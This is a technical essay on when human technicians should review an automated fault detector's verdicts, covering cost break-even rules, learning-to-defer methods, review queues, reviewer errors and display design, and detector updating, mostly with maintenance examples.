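Reviewing a "normal" verdict saves money only if the machine is faulty and the technician finds the fault. Let p be the chance that the machine is faulty, d the chance that the technician finds the fault if there is one, M the cost of a miss and R the cost of a review. A review is worth making when

p × d × M > R

M is the plant's loss, such as wasted energy or further damage, from leaving the fault until something else reveals it. The plant pays for the repair either way, so M excludes the repair cost, except for any increase caused by the delay.

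### The break-even point

Suppose a review costs $60, a miss costs $2,000 and technicians find 70% of the faults they are sent to look for. The break-even value of p is 60 / (0.7 × 2,000), or 4.3%. In the earlier example of 10,000 readings, 7.5% of the 480 uncertain negatives were faults. If each of the 480 needs a separate visit, a review saves $105 on average and costs $60, so reviewing them all gains the plant $21,600. Random checks of "normal" verdicts, of which 0.94% were wrong, would lose about $47 per visit.

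Some visits can lose money even when the average visit is profitable. Suppose the more doubtful half of the list contains 30 of the 36 faults. A visit in that half returns $175 on average, but a visit in the other half returns only $35, which is less than it costs. Dropping the second half would raise the total gain to $27,600. A plant that can choose its review budget should therefore extend the list until p falls to the break-even point.

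Technicians also sometimes "find" a fault in a healthy machine. If they do this with probability w, and the needless repair costs N, the rule becomes

p × d × M − (1 − p) × w × N > R

which gives a break-even point of

p = (R + w × N) / (d × M + w × N)

If a needless repair costs $500 and has a 5% chance of happening, the break-even point rises from 4.3% to 6.0%. If the chance is 10%, the break-even point is 7.6%, and the average case on the list is no longer worth a visit.

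### Chow's rule

The same reasoning is much older than neural network ensembles. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits that paper with the version based on penalties for wrong answers and for declining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier should decline whenever its best answer has a probability greater than c of being wrong.

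A "normal" verdict has probability p of being wrong, so Chow's rule with c = R / (d × M) is the same as the break-even rule, but only if a review costs the same and works equally well for every case. In the first example, c is 0.043.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates of p contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Such errors are likely for mild faults missing from the training data. A plant can correct its estimates by grouping reviewed cases by doubt score and counting how many in each group were faults. It would also need to randomly check some accepted cases.

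Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, apply similar reasoning to a fixed review budget. Their system answers automatically when p is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a person. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and the reviewer is always right, the value of a review is proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the best cases to review are those with p nearest 50%.

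When a missed fault and a false alarm have very different costs, the cases most worth reviewing are far from a fault probability of 50%. If p is the probability of a fault and M is the cost of missing one, reviewing a "normal" verdict can save p × M, and reviewing an alarm can save (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Review is most valuable where these two amounts are equal. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, they are equal at a p of about 1%, so a plant that sent technicians the cases nearest 50% would be reviewing the wrong ones.

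### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case sent to the expert. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training a model to account for the expert's strengths and weaknesses too, which they called learning to defer. Their example is a melanoma detection program that is poor at recognising unpigmented tumours and has low confidence on them. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these tumours, the program should still answer.

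Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective as the error rate of the model and expert together. Let h(x) be the model's answer for reading x, m the expert's answer and z the true state. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The quantity to minimise is

E[ 1{h(x) ≠ z} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ z} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's errors on the rest. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert's chance of being right on that case is at least as high as the model's.

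A computer cannot easily minimise this quantity directly, so Mozannar and Sontag give the network one extra output, for "defer", and train it on a smoother loss:

−log q(z) − 1{m = z} × log q(defer)

The outputs q are positive and add up to 1. The first term always raises the output for the correct label. The second raises the "defer" output, but only on training cases that the expert got right. They prove that, with ideal training, each label's output is proportional to that label's probability, and the "defer" output to the expert's chance of being right. Choosing the largest output then follows the best rule.

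Training the two parts together can also change what the model learns. In a toy example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. The model can only draw a straight boundary. If it trains on all the cases, it separates neither group well, but if it leaves the larger group to the expert, it can handle the smaller one. A fault detector might similarly concentrate on the faults that technicians tend to overlook.

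This objective counts all errors equally, which would be a poor choice for a plant where missed faults are expensive. Mozannar and Sontag's general version allows other costs. With costs included, it amounts to the break-even rule with d and w estimated separately for each case.

### When doubt is a poor guide

Ranking "normal" verdicts by p alone gives the right order if d, w and the costs are the same for every case. Madras and colleagues prove a related result, that if the expert's expected loss is constant, learning to defer reduces to the older approach with a fixed penalty for declining. The simplest example is an expert who never errs, as assumed in the Berkeley tests.

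Real technicians are better at finding some faults than others. The figures in the next table are invented, with a miss again costing $2,000.

| Doubtful "normal" verdict | Chance of a fault | Chance the technician finds it | Cost of the visit | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible condenser fouling | 15% | 90% | $60 | $210 |
| Possible slight leak, ordinary visit | 30% | 5% | $60 | −$30 |
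| Possible slight leak, visit with a leak detector | 30% | 80% | $150 | $330 |

Ranking cases by doubt puts the leak first, although an ordinary visit for it loses money. The leak has barely changed the readings, so the model fails to diagnose it, and a technician who looks at the same gauges sees a chiller working normally. The visit may even do harm if the plant then records the machine as checked and healthy.

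A technician helps most by obtaining information that the model lacks. In Madras and colleagues' setup, the expert sees extra data. For a chiller, a technician could get such data by opening the condenser or testing for a refrigerant leak. The plant should therefore decide what kind of inspection to order as well as whether to order one, and the more expensive visit is better here.

### The records a learned rule needs

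To learn a deferral rule, engineers need the sensor readings, the machine's true state and the technician's verdict for each training case. Ordinary maintenance records seldom contain all three. They include few verdicts on machines that the detector classified as normal. The technician's verdict is also usually the only record of the true state, so engineers cannot tell when the technician was wrong.

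The plant could get better records by having a second technician repeat some inspections with more thorough tests, or by introducing harmless faults on purpose. Madras and colleagues suggest that the verdicts don't have to come from one particular person, because people tend to make similar mistakes. The plant could therefore pool records from several technicians.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reduces the number of expert answers needed for training. Standard methods for several experts ask every expert about every case. The new method picks one expert at random for each case and asks only if the deferral rules still under consideration disagree enough about that expert. On ten public datasets, it matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries.

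Much of that saving comes from having several experts. With two, asking at most one per case already halves the queries, so a plant with a single technician would save less. The experts were also simulated, and each was always right about one class and guessed on the others. For most plants, it would be more realistic to start with rough estimates of d for each fault type, from a few dozen test inspections, than with a learned rule.

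### Costs and doubt on a welding line

*Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning* (Chen and Zeng, 2026) tests a system that inspects photographs of welds. The system uses both uncertainty and explicit costs to decide whether to accept a weld, reject it or ask a person. The costs come from a public competition.

| Action | Weld is good | Weld is defective |
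|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.4 | 3,000 |
| Reject | 30 | 26.4 |
| Ask a person | 20 | 41 |

If p is the chance of a defect, the expected costs are 0.4 + 2,999.6p for accepting, 30 − 3.6p for rejecting and 20 + 21p for asking. Asking is cheapest when p is between 0.66% and 41%. The lower limit is close to R / M, the value the break-even rule gives for a person who is always right. Above 41%, rejecting the weld without asking anyone is cheaper. A maintenance team has a similar option only if it can act without an inspection, for example by replacing a cheap filter.

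The margin in favour of asking a technician is small. If asking cost about 50% more, it would no longer be the cheapest action at any value of p.

Good welds outnumber defective ones by about 45 to 1 in this data, and networks trained on such imbalanced data often give unreliable probabilities for the rare class. The system therefore first identifies welds with uncertain diagnoses using conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to set limits on uncertainty. It then compares costs only for those welds.

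1. Take labelled images that the network has not trained on, and separate the good welds from the defective ones.
2. Give each image a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label.
3. For each class, find the limit that a chosen share of its images, say 95%, do not exceed.
4. For a new image, keep every label whose strangeness score is within that label's limit.
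5. If exactly one label remains, use it. If both or neither remain, choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

Step 4 is guaranteed to keep the correct label for at least the chosen share of each class, provided that new welds resemble the calibration images. This guarantee is weaker in practice because the calibration set had only 49 defective welds, and only about half of them were used to set the limits. To guarantee more than about 96% for defects, the system would have to keep "defective" as a possible label for every weld. The guarantee also doesn't cover the final decision in step 5, which depends on the network's probabilities again.

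Chen and Zeng tested two networks at the normal review cost and at ten times that cost. Without help, the plain network caught about 50% of defects, while the second caught 91% because its training gave extra weight to defects. The table shows the average cost per weld.

| Method | Weighted network, normal cost | Weighted network, tenfold cost | Plain network, normal cost | Plain network, tenfold cost |
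|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 7.49 | 7.49 | 33.85 | 33.85 |
| Cost comparison for every weld | 9.15 | 10.50 | 9.44 | 11.28 |
| Conformal step, all doubtful welds to a person | 5.87 | 17.46 | 7.96 | 15.58 |
| Conformal step, then cost comparison | 5.89 | 6.49 | 9.21 | 9.59 |

At the normal review cost, sending every doubtful weld to a person cost no more than adding the cost comparison, and it cost clearly less on the plain network. The comparison reduced costs only when review cost ten times as much, and it did so by sending no welds to people. The results at that higher cost are therefore not evidence about human review.

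For the weighted network, comparing costs for every weld was worse than ignoring costs. The formula is correct, so the probabilities must be wrong. A standard correction that rescales all the network's outputs by one factor raised the average cost of decisions made this way, perhaps because the many good welds largely determine the factor.

Chen and Zeng argue that each class needs its own limit. With the tenfold cost, the plain network's detection rate was 87% with separate limits but fell to 7% with one shared limit. The 7% counts only defects that the system labelled defective without help. The paper's costs and referral rates imply that the system sent about 80 of the 100 test defects to a person, who is always right in this test, and passed only about 12 as sound. The shared limit still cost more, mainly because it sent more welds for review.

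### Queues and unequal technicians

A fixed review cost makes sense only if a technician is free. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. Each question adds a cost for every round it waits. The best policy is to defer when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the review cost plus the cost of all the extra waiting the question will cause. A case therefore has to be more doubtful to justify joining a longer queue.

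Waiting costs build up quickly. If b cases are waiting, no more arrive and the experts have a chance μ of finishing one case per round, the expected cost of clearing the queue is

h × b(b + 1) / (2μ)

where h is the cost of keeping one case waiting for one round. Doubling the queue roughly quadruples the cost.

The system estimates the model's accuracy only from questions that experts have reviewed. After a few correct answers early on, it could overestimate the model's accuracy at some confidence level, stop deferring those questions, and so never get the reviews needed to correct the estimate. To prevent this, the algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of accuracy until it has enough reviews. A plant that reviews only uncertain diagnoses has the same problem, because it would miss errors in the diagnoses its ensemble is certain about.

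Technicians also differ from one another. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that when each person or model can take only a set share of the work, the best policy gives each case to the one with the highest

expected accuracy on the case − price of that person's time

The penalty for using a person's time is the same for every case and is just high enough to keep them within their share of cases. Suppose a senior technician finds 90% of leaks and 95% of fouling, and a junior one finds 40% and 90%. The senior technician is better at both, but after subtracting a penalty of 0.2 from their detection rates, they should take the leaks (0.7 against 0.4) and leave the fouling to the junior (0.75 against 0.9).

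In practice nobody knows in advance how accurate each person is or what penalty to place on sending them cases. The method estimates accuracy from results and raises the penalty whenever a person receives more than their share. In one test, it divided medical images equally between two classifiers trained at different hospitals. Its error rate while learning was about 23%, compared with 16% for a benchmark that was given the results in advance and had no workload limits. The method assumes that the correct answer arrives immediately, whereas a plant might wait months to learn that a technician overlooked a leak.

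### Tired technicians and changing skill

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model an expert whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. Every deferred case adds to the expert's workload, so deferring a case now makes later deferrals less useful. They use reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for correct answers) to train a policy that bases each decision on both the case and the number of cases the expert has already handled. Upper and lower limits keep the total workload near a target.

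The policy's benefit was larger when the expert tired, but faster fatigue did not increase it further. Without extra training for each fatigue pattern, the policy beat the best competing method by 2.5 points when the expert stayed accurate, 4.6 points when the expert tired at a normal rate and 4.2 points when the expert tired rapidly. Each method's score was the system's accuracy averaged over all possible divisions of work.

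In the model, every case is equally tiring and the expert does not recover during a session. These assumptions may fit someone reading a hundred images in a row better than a technician who walks between machines. The model also does not include the option of leaving a doubtful case until the next morning, which a plant can do. Waiting may do very little harm if the fault develops slowly.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, instead of assuming a particular fatigue curve. The network receives as input whether the expert was right on the last deferred case whose result is known. Their main test used simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people who had labelled everyday pictures. Replaying those people's actual answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and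 0.8 points, though the last was too small to confirm with 200 answers.

Most of the improvement came from learning how accuracy usually changes during a session. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. This is useful for maintenance, where such feedback is slow, because a plant could gain most of the benefit from knowing how far into a shift the technician is. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of experts' accuracy to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to decide which cases to send to an expert.

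The next table lists the main result for each method. The tests mostly used images or written questions.

| Paper | Method | Main result | Experts in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saketos and colleagues | Add waiting costs to the review cost, and learn the model's accuracy from finished reviews | A variant of the method had the lowest excess cost in all six main comparisons | Simulated and always right |
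| Wu and colleagues | Subtract a price for each person's time from their expected accuracy | Fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares of work | Mostly other models, plus recorded human answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Track the expert's workload and learn a policy within workload limits | 0.9 to 3.0 points better than the best alternative on four image collections | Simulated |
| Mou and colleagues | Use time and the expert's recent record to predict current accuracy | 0.9 to 3.3 points better than a system that ignores time, for three annotators | Simulated from real accuracy curves |

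### When hundreds of readings become doubtful at once

In another invented example, a site has 400 air-handling units, and each gets one verdict a day. On an ordinary day the method flags 10 uncertain negatives, one of which is a real fault. Technicians can make 12 extra visits a day. One night, the units' shared outdoor temperature sensor begins to drift, and the next morning the method flags 300 units.

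The list still includes the usual 10 units, one of which is faulty. The other 290 are no more likely to be faulty than any accepted unit, say 0.5%, so they contain about 1.5 faults. The share of listed units that are faulty has fallen from 10% to about 0.8%, far below the 4.3% break-even point. Visiting all 300 units would cost $18,000 and prevent about $3,400 in losses.

With a fixed cut-off, all 300 units join the queue. Technicians can make 12 visits a day, so clearing them would take 25 days if nothing else arrived. But the usual 10 cases still arrive every day, leaving only two visits a day for the backlog, so it would take about five months. At one visit per time slot, a normal queue of 10 cases waits a total of 55 slots, while 300 cases wait 45,150, which is about 820 times as much waiting for a queue 30 times as long.

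Sending only the 12 most doubtful cases keeps the workload steady, but it usually misses the real fault if a faulty sensor has raised the other units' doubt scores to the same level as the failing unit's. Those 12 cases then contain about 0.1 real faults on average instead of one. A rule that becomes stricter as the queue grows has the same weakness, because the doubt score no longer separates the real fault from the rest. The queueing model also assumes that cases arrive independently with a stable mix of confidence levels, and a sensor fault violates both assumptions.

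Treating the 300 verdicts as one case takes much less technician time. Independent faults would hardly ever appear on 300 units overnight, so a technician should first check whatever those units share. If the technician finds the bad sensor, engineers can substitute readings from a nearby weather station and score the units again, which brings the list back to about 10.

A change of season is harder to correct because there is no sensor to repair. Engineers can compare the units with one another in the same weather and send technicians to those that differ most from the group. They also need new labelled readings to reset both cut-offs, and inspecting a random sample of the 300 would supply some. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.3% of the 300 are faulty, technicians would have to find 69 healthy units in a row, which would take nearly six days of visits even if they never overlooked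 a fault.

Sometimes the shared cause is a real fault, such as a failing pump that starves many units of chilled water. Random visits would reveal such a fault much sooner. If half of the 300 units were faulty and technicians found 70% of the faults, six random visits would find at least one fault about 92% of the time.

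## What technicians do with the cases they receive

The model checks every reading, and technicians confirm or reject its alarms and inspect the uncertain negatives. The Berkeley tests assumed that technicians never err, but in experiments people make many errors on similar cases. The number of errors depends partly on how common faults are and on what the screen shows.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has begun to use a similar division of labour to inspect metal parts. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (Szklarzewski, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks suspicious areas on photographs of the parts. An inspector accepts, rejects or redraws each marked area, then decides whether the part passes. Inspectors used to view the photographs in one program and log their decisions in a spreadsheet, which did not record where on the part they had seen a defect. The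 new software records the location, so a supervisor can compare a trainee's decisions with an expert's.

### What a technician can add

Technicians are most useful when they have information that the model lacks. A hand-held gauge can show whether a pressure sensor has drifted. The repair log may show that a contractor topped up the refrigerant twice this year, which suggests a leak, or replaced a valve yesterday, which might explain an odd reading.

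Staff also know what the machine was doing at the time. In *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) monitored an industrial loom that alternated between weaving and standing idle. Detectors can wrongly flag the switch between the two as a fault, so the team added a rule that suppresses alarms when the loom carries no load.

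Extra information is worth collecting only if it could change what the technician does next. Suppose a chiller has a 15% chance of a slight leak, a visit with a leak detector costs $150 and finds 80% of leaks, and a missed leak costs $2,000. The visit saves a net $90 on average. Suppose also that 70% of leaking chillers have a recent top-up in their repair log, compared with 10% of healthy ones. If the log shows no top-up, the chance of a leak falls to about 6% and the visit is no longer worthwhile. Checking the log first raises the average net saving to about $140. If the chance of a leak starts at 30%, the visit is worthwhile whatever the log shows, so checking it first saves nothing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a diagnostic display could use this kind of calculation to request more information.

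### A technician who misses one fault in five

In the earlier example of 10,000 readings, 300 are faulty. The ensemble raises alarms on 210 of these, lists 36 as uncertain negatives and accepts the other 54 as normal. The table shows what happens if technicians recognise only 80% of the faults that reach them.

| Reason for the miss | Technicians never err | Technicians recognise 80% |
|---|---|---|
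| Technician rejects a real alarm | 0 | 42 |
| Technician overlooks a fault on the second list | 0 | 7 |
| Nobody reviews the reading | 54 | 54 |
| **Total missed** | **54** | **103** |
| Total missed without a second list | 90 | 132 |

The second list now cuts misses by 22%, compared with 40% for technicians who never err. Technicians reject 42 real alarms, more than the 29 faults they find on the second list. Raising their recognition rate from 80% to 90% would recover about 25 more faults, nearly as many as the second list does, without extra visits. A plant considering a second list should therefore also check how often its technicians dismiss real alarms.

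A second person could settle disputes between the technician and the model, as in the healthcare version of the method. If this person also recognises 80% of faults, independently of the technician, they would reinstate 34 of the 42 rejected alarms. The rule works badly on the second list, because a technician who overlooks a fault there agrees with the model, so the second person never sees the case. They would see the 29 faults that technicians find, and would wrongly overrule about 6 of them. Total misses would fall to about 75, or to about 70 if the second person checked only rejected alarms.

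That means re-examining up to 232 alarms, since the first technician should also have rejected the 190 false ones. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a second technician is more likely to miss a fault that was mild enough for the first to miss.

### Overlooking rare faults

Technicians may also do worse on the second list than on the alarms, because people overlook more targets when targets are rare. In the example, 52.5% of alarms are real, but only 7.5% of uncertain negatives are faults. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the same effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

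If technicians recognised 80% of the faults behind alarms but only 65% of those on the second list, they would find 23 faults on that list instead of 29. The experiments used pictures that people judge in seconds, so the effect may be smaller for a technician who follows a fixed set of measurements, though it may be just as large for one who scans graphs at a desk.

The effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback on accuracy improved detection. These bursts also increased false alarms. One later study did find a benefit from using two searchers, so the evidence on that remedy is mixed.

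In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added trials with known answers to a search task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and a T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. Adding 50 trials with known answers, either in one block or scattered throughout, raised the share of real targets the students found, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. Later experiments suggested that the added targets helped by making that kind of target seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

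A plant could add archived readings from known faults to the cases that technicians review on screen. Archived readings from leaks would probably do little to help detect fouling, so the plant would need examples of each fault that matters. The added cases would also show how often technicians recognise a fault.

### What to show the technician

The screen can show technicians that the model is uncertain, what it predicted, or both. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared these options using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. An ensemble classified each photograph as containing an animal or not, and deferred when its score fell in a range where it was often wrong. The researchers recruited 198 people online and gave each 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the model's prediction was right for half.

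People were right 61.9% of the time when the screen showed only that the model had deferred, and 58.4% of the time when it showed nothing about the model. Showing the prediction made them less accurate on average. Correct predictions raised accuracy, but by less than wrong ones lowered it. On photographs the model got wrong, accuracy was 41.9% when the screen showed only the prediction, compared with about 51% under the other conditions.

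People also did worse on the photographs that the model had misclassified, even when they couldn't see its prediction. They were right on 50.5% of these, which is no better than guessing, and on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly. On a broad set of photographs, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time. The groups and photographs differed, but the gap suggests that a technician's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to their performance on deferred cases.

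Hiding the prediction is difficult with uncertain negatives, because the list's name reveals it. A plant could put alarms and uncertain negatives in one queue marked "inspect" and have a supervisor decide which are urgent. In the example, 28% of the cases in this queue would be faults, which might also make technicians search more carefully than they would with uncertain negatives alone. None of these studies tested such a queue.

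A notice that the model has deferred can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination. Each clinician first handled three cases without a model. In the next six, one group saw all the model's predictions, while the other saw a notice of deferral in place of the wrong ones. The researchers also withheld a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers the decisions for which the second group saw that notice, and the matching decisions in the other conditions.

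| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Notice of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still left out more of the treatments patients needed. Most simulations of deferral assume that clinicians will behave as if there were no model, but these clinicians did not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean this. Clinicians may also have given more weight to conditions whose predictions they could see.

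The rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher than without a model among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, and 2 points higher among those who had. The second group also included more physicians and more older people, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

Participants in the wildlife task answered one question per photograph, whereas the clinicians saw some predictions and not others. A chiller display that showed fouling as likely and left refrigerant leak blank would resemble the clinical test. Stating on the screen that technicians still need to check for a leak would be safer. If the notice raised technicians' miss rate by 11 percentage points on the second list, they would miss about 4 more of its 36 faults.

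### Explanations and trust

There is less evidence from maintenance staff. Idaho National Laboratory worked with a nuclear utility on a display for the people who monitor plant equipment. The display shows the model's diagnosis and confidence beside the current readings, a 24-hour forecast and a chart of the readings that contributed most to the diagnosis. Walker and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify" because operators can check the diagnosis against data they already know how to interpret.

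The display also shows how far the current readings lie from the training data. The laboratory had tested this distance measure with models that predicted a motor's temperature under unusual conditions. A random forest gave ranges that should have contained the true temperature 95% of the time, but they contained it only 43% of the time for the readings nearest the training data and 4% of the time for the most distant. A confidence figure alone would have misled an operator in both cases.

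The laboratory showed a simplified version to people at a nuclear instrumentation conference and received 32 survey responses. Of the respondents, 27 agreed that the display gave enough information for them to trust its recommendation, and 28 agreed that the chart of contributing readings helped. Only 7 would trust the model over their own conclusion if the two conflicted, while 9 would not and 16 were neutral. These answers measure stated trust, and the respondents were probably not the operators for whom the laboratory designed the display. The report proposes a further study to compare decisions made with and without the model's recommendation.

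Trust in a model matters less if using it doesn't improve decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with a model did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two, person or model, was better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that this shortfall disappears if the analysis includes only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

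When people were more accurate than the model, the combination outperformed both (effect size 0.46), but when the model was more accurate, the combination did worse than the model alone (effect size 0.54). One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people scored 81% and the model 73%, and together they scored 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the model 73%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to accept advice.

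This is another reason to send technicians the cases where an inspection gives them an advantage over the model. In more than 95% of the systems in the review, a person made every final decision. Those systems therefore resemble the handling of alarms more than the whole method, in which the model decides most cases alone. Only three experiments gave people and models separate parts of a task, too few to show whether dividing the task works better.

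Explanations made no clear difference in the original review. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed its 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. No study deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

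Technicians get quick feedback if they open a machine and find a blocked tube, but not if they wrongly dismiss a leak. A plant could send them the later history of machines they passed as healthy.

If technicians keep getting alarms for plainly healthy machines, they may also stop taking the doubtful verdicts on the second list seriously. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) draws on evidence that people lose trust in a model when it contradicts them on cases they feel sure about. In the paper's mathematical model, a person who disagrees with the advice on 30% of those cases will follow it on only 70% of the cases where they are unsure. The exact relationship is an assumption, because the paper tests the idea on simulated decisions based on real people's accuracy and confidence.

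### A language model as second reader

A language model could read the sensor summary and the detector's diagnosis, then give a second opinion before anyone visits the machine. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested this on 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. Each run was either normal or had one of five faults. Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed each run first without and then with the answer from a specialist model, a logistic regression trained on other runs.

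| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models alone (average) | 64.67% |
| Language models with the specialist's answer (average) | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect choice between the two separate answers | 92.76% |

The specialist's answer helped the language models, but using it directly would have worked better. Most of the loss came from correct answers that the models did not adopt. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model had been wrong, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. The opposite error was much rarer. The language model changed its correct answer in 15 of the 99 cases where only it had been right.

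Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. When Kim told the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either, they gave up fewer correct answers but ignored more good advice, and accuracy was 76.1%. Reminding them of their own earlier diagnosis lowered accuracy to 72.2%. Kim also tried a setting with more reasoning on four of the models, which raised their accuracy without advice by 5.2 points but their accuracy with advice by only 2.2, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. One possible cause is that the prompt said the specialist's answer was not physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it.

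The models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 useful corrections but kept only 3 of the 12 correct answers that the specialist contradicted. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct answers but accepted none of 15 useful corrections.

A plant could instead keep the two diagnoses separate and send disagreements to a technician. In Kim's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 alone was as accurate as the specialist, and exactly one of the two was right in 30 of the 150 runs. A technician who settled all 30 correctly would raise accuracy to 93.3%, but would have to review at least a fifth of the cases. The gain might be smaller with another specialist, because Kim's selection rule favoured one that made plenty of errors for the language models to correct.

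This would miss faults that both sources classify as normal, and Kim did not test language models specifically on uncertain negatives. A language model given only the sensor summary has no more information than the detector. It might contribute more if it also had the repair log and technicians' notes, which a detector trained on sensor data cannot use.

### Using corrections to update the detector

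The simplest way to use technicians' findings is to retrain the detector on them periodically, and the Los Alamos software stores finished inspections for this purpose. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, tested a faster way on photographs of 15 kinds of product and material. Their detector, a version of PatchCore, stores numerical descriptions of small patches from normal photographs. It scores a new photograph by how far its most unusual patch is from the stored ones.

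A reviewer can correct this detector without retraining it. If a normal photograph raised an alarm, the system adds that photograph's patches to its memory. If a defective photograph passed as normal, the system deletes the five stored patches closest to the photograph's strangest patch, so similar defects should score higher in future.

When the detector started with ten normal photographs of each product, corrections improved detection for 12 of the 15 products. They typically closed about two-thirds of the gap to an uncorrected detector built from the full training set. But nearly all the benefit seems to come from correcting false alarms. The team tested the two types of correction separately on toothbrushes, using a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An average of 7.5 false-alarm corrections raised the score on new photographs from 0.826 to 0.972, while the score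 after an average of 8.8 missed-defect corrections was 0.814.

Deleting patches fails because a missed defect looks much like something normal, and the deleted patches are also needed to recognise normal products. When the team tried a separate memory of confirmed defects on three products, detection got much worse for two of them.

This is discouraging for a review list meant to find missed faults, but it applies to detectors that learn only from normal examples. An ensemble trained on labelled faults can also learn from missed ones, as the retinal ensembles did from extra early-stage images. Experts can also correct the reasoning behind an alarm. On the loom, an expert reviewed the detector's rules after each fault and, after the second, added a rule for high current with a distorted waveform. The third fault fitted the existing rules, but three faults are too few to show that such rules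 will fit later ones.

Corrections can also make a detector worse without anyone noticing. When Abbas and colleagues began with the full training set, corrections significantly harmed detection for 4 of the 15 product types, even though results on the reviewed photographs kept improving. Adding only patches unlike those already stored reduced that number to one. Engineers therefore need a set of labelled cases that they never use for corrections.

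The reviewer in this study was a simulation that always gave the right label. In the worked example, technicians who recognise 80% of faults reject 232 alarms, and 42 of those (18%) are real faults. If engineers feed all 232 back as false alarms, they teach the detector to accept faults as normal. The damage would be greatest in a new detector with little data. The ten-photograph memory held 78 patches, and a single wrong label could add as many as 784 patches from a defective product.

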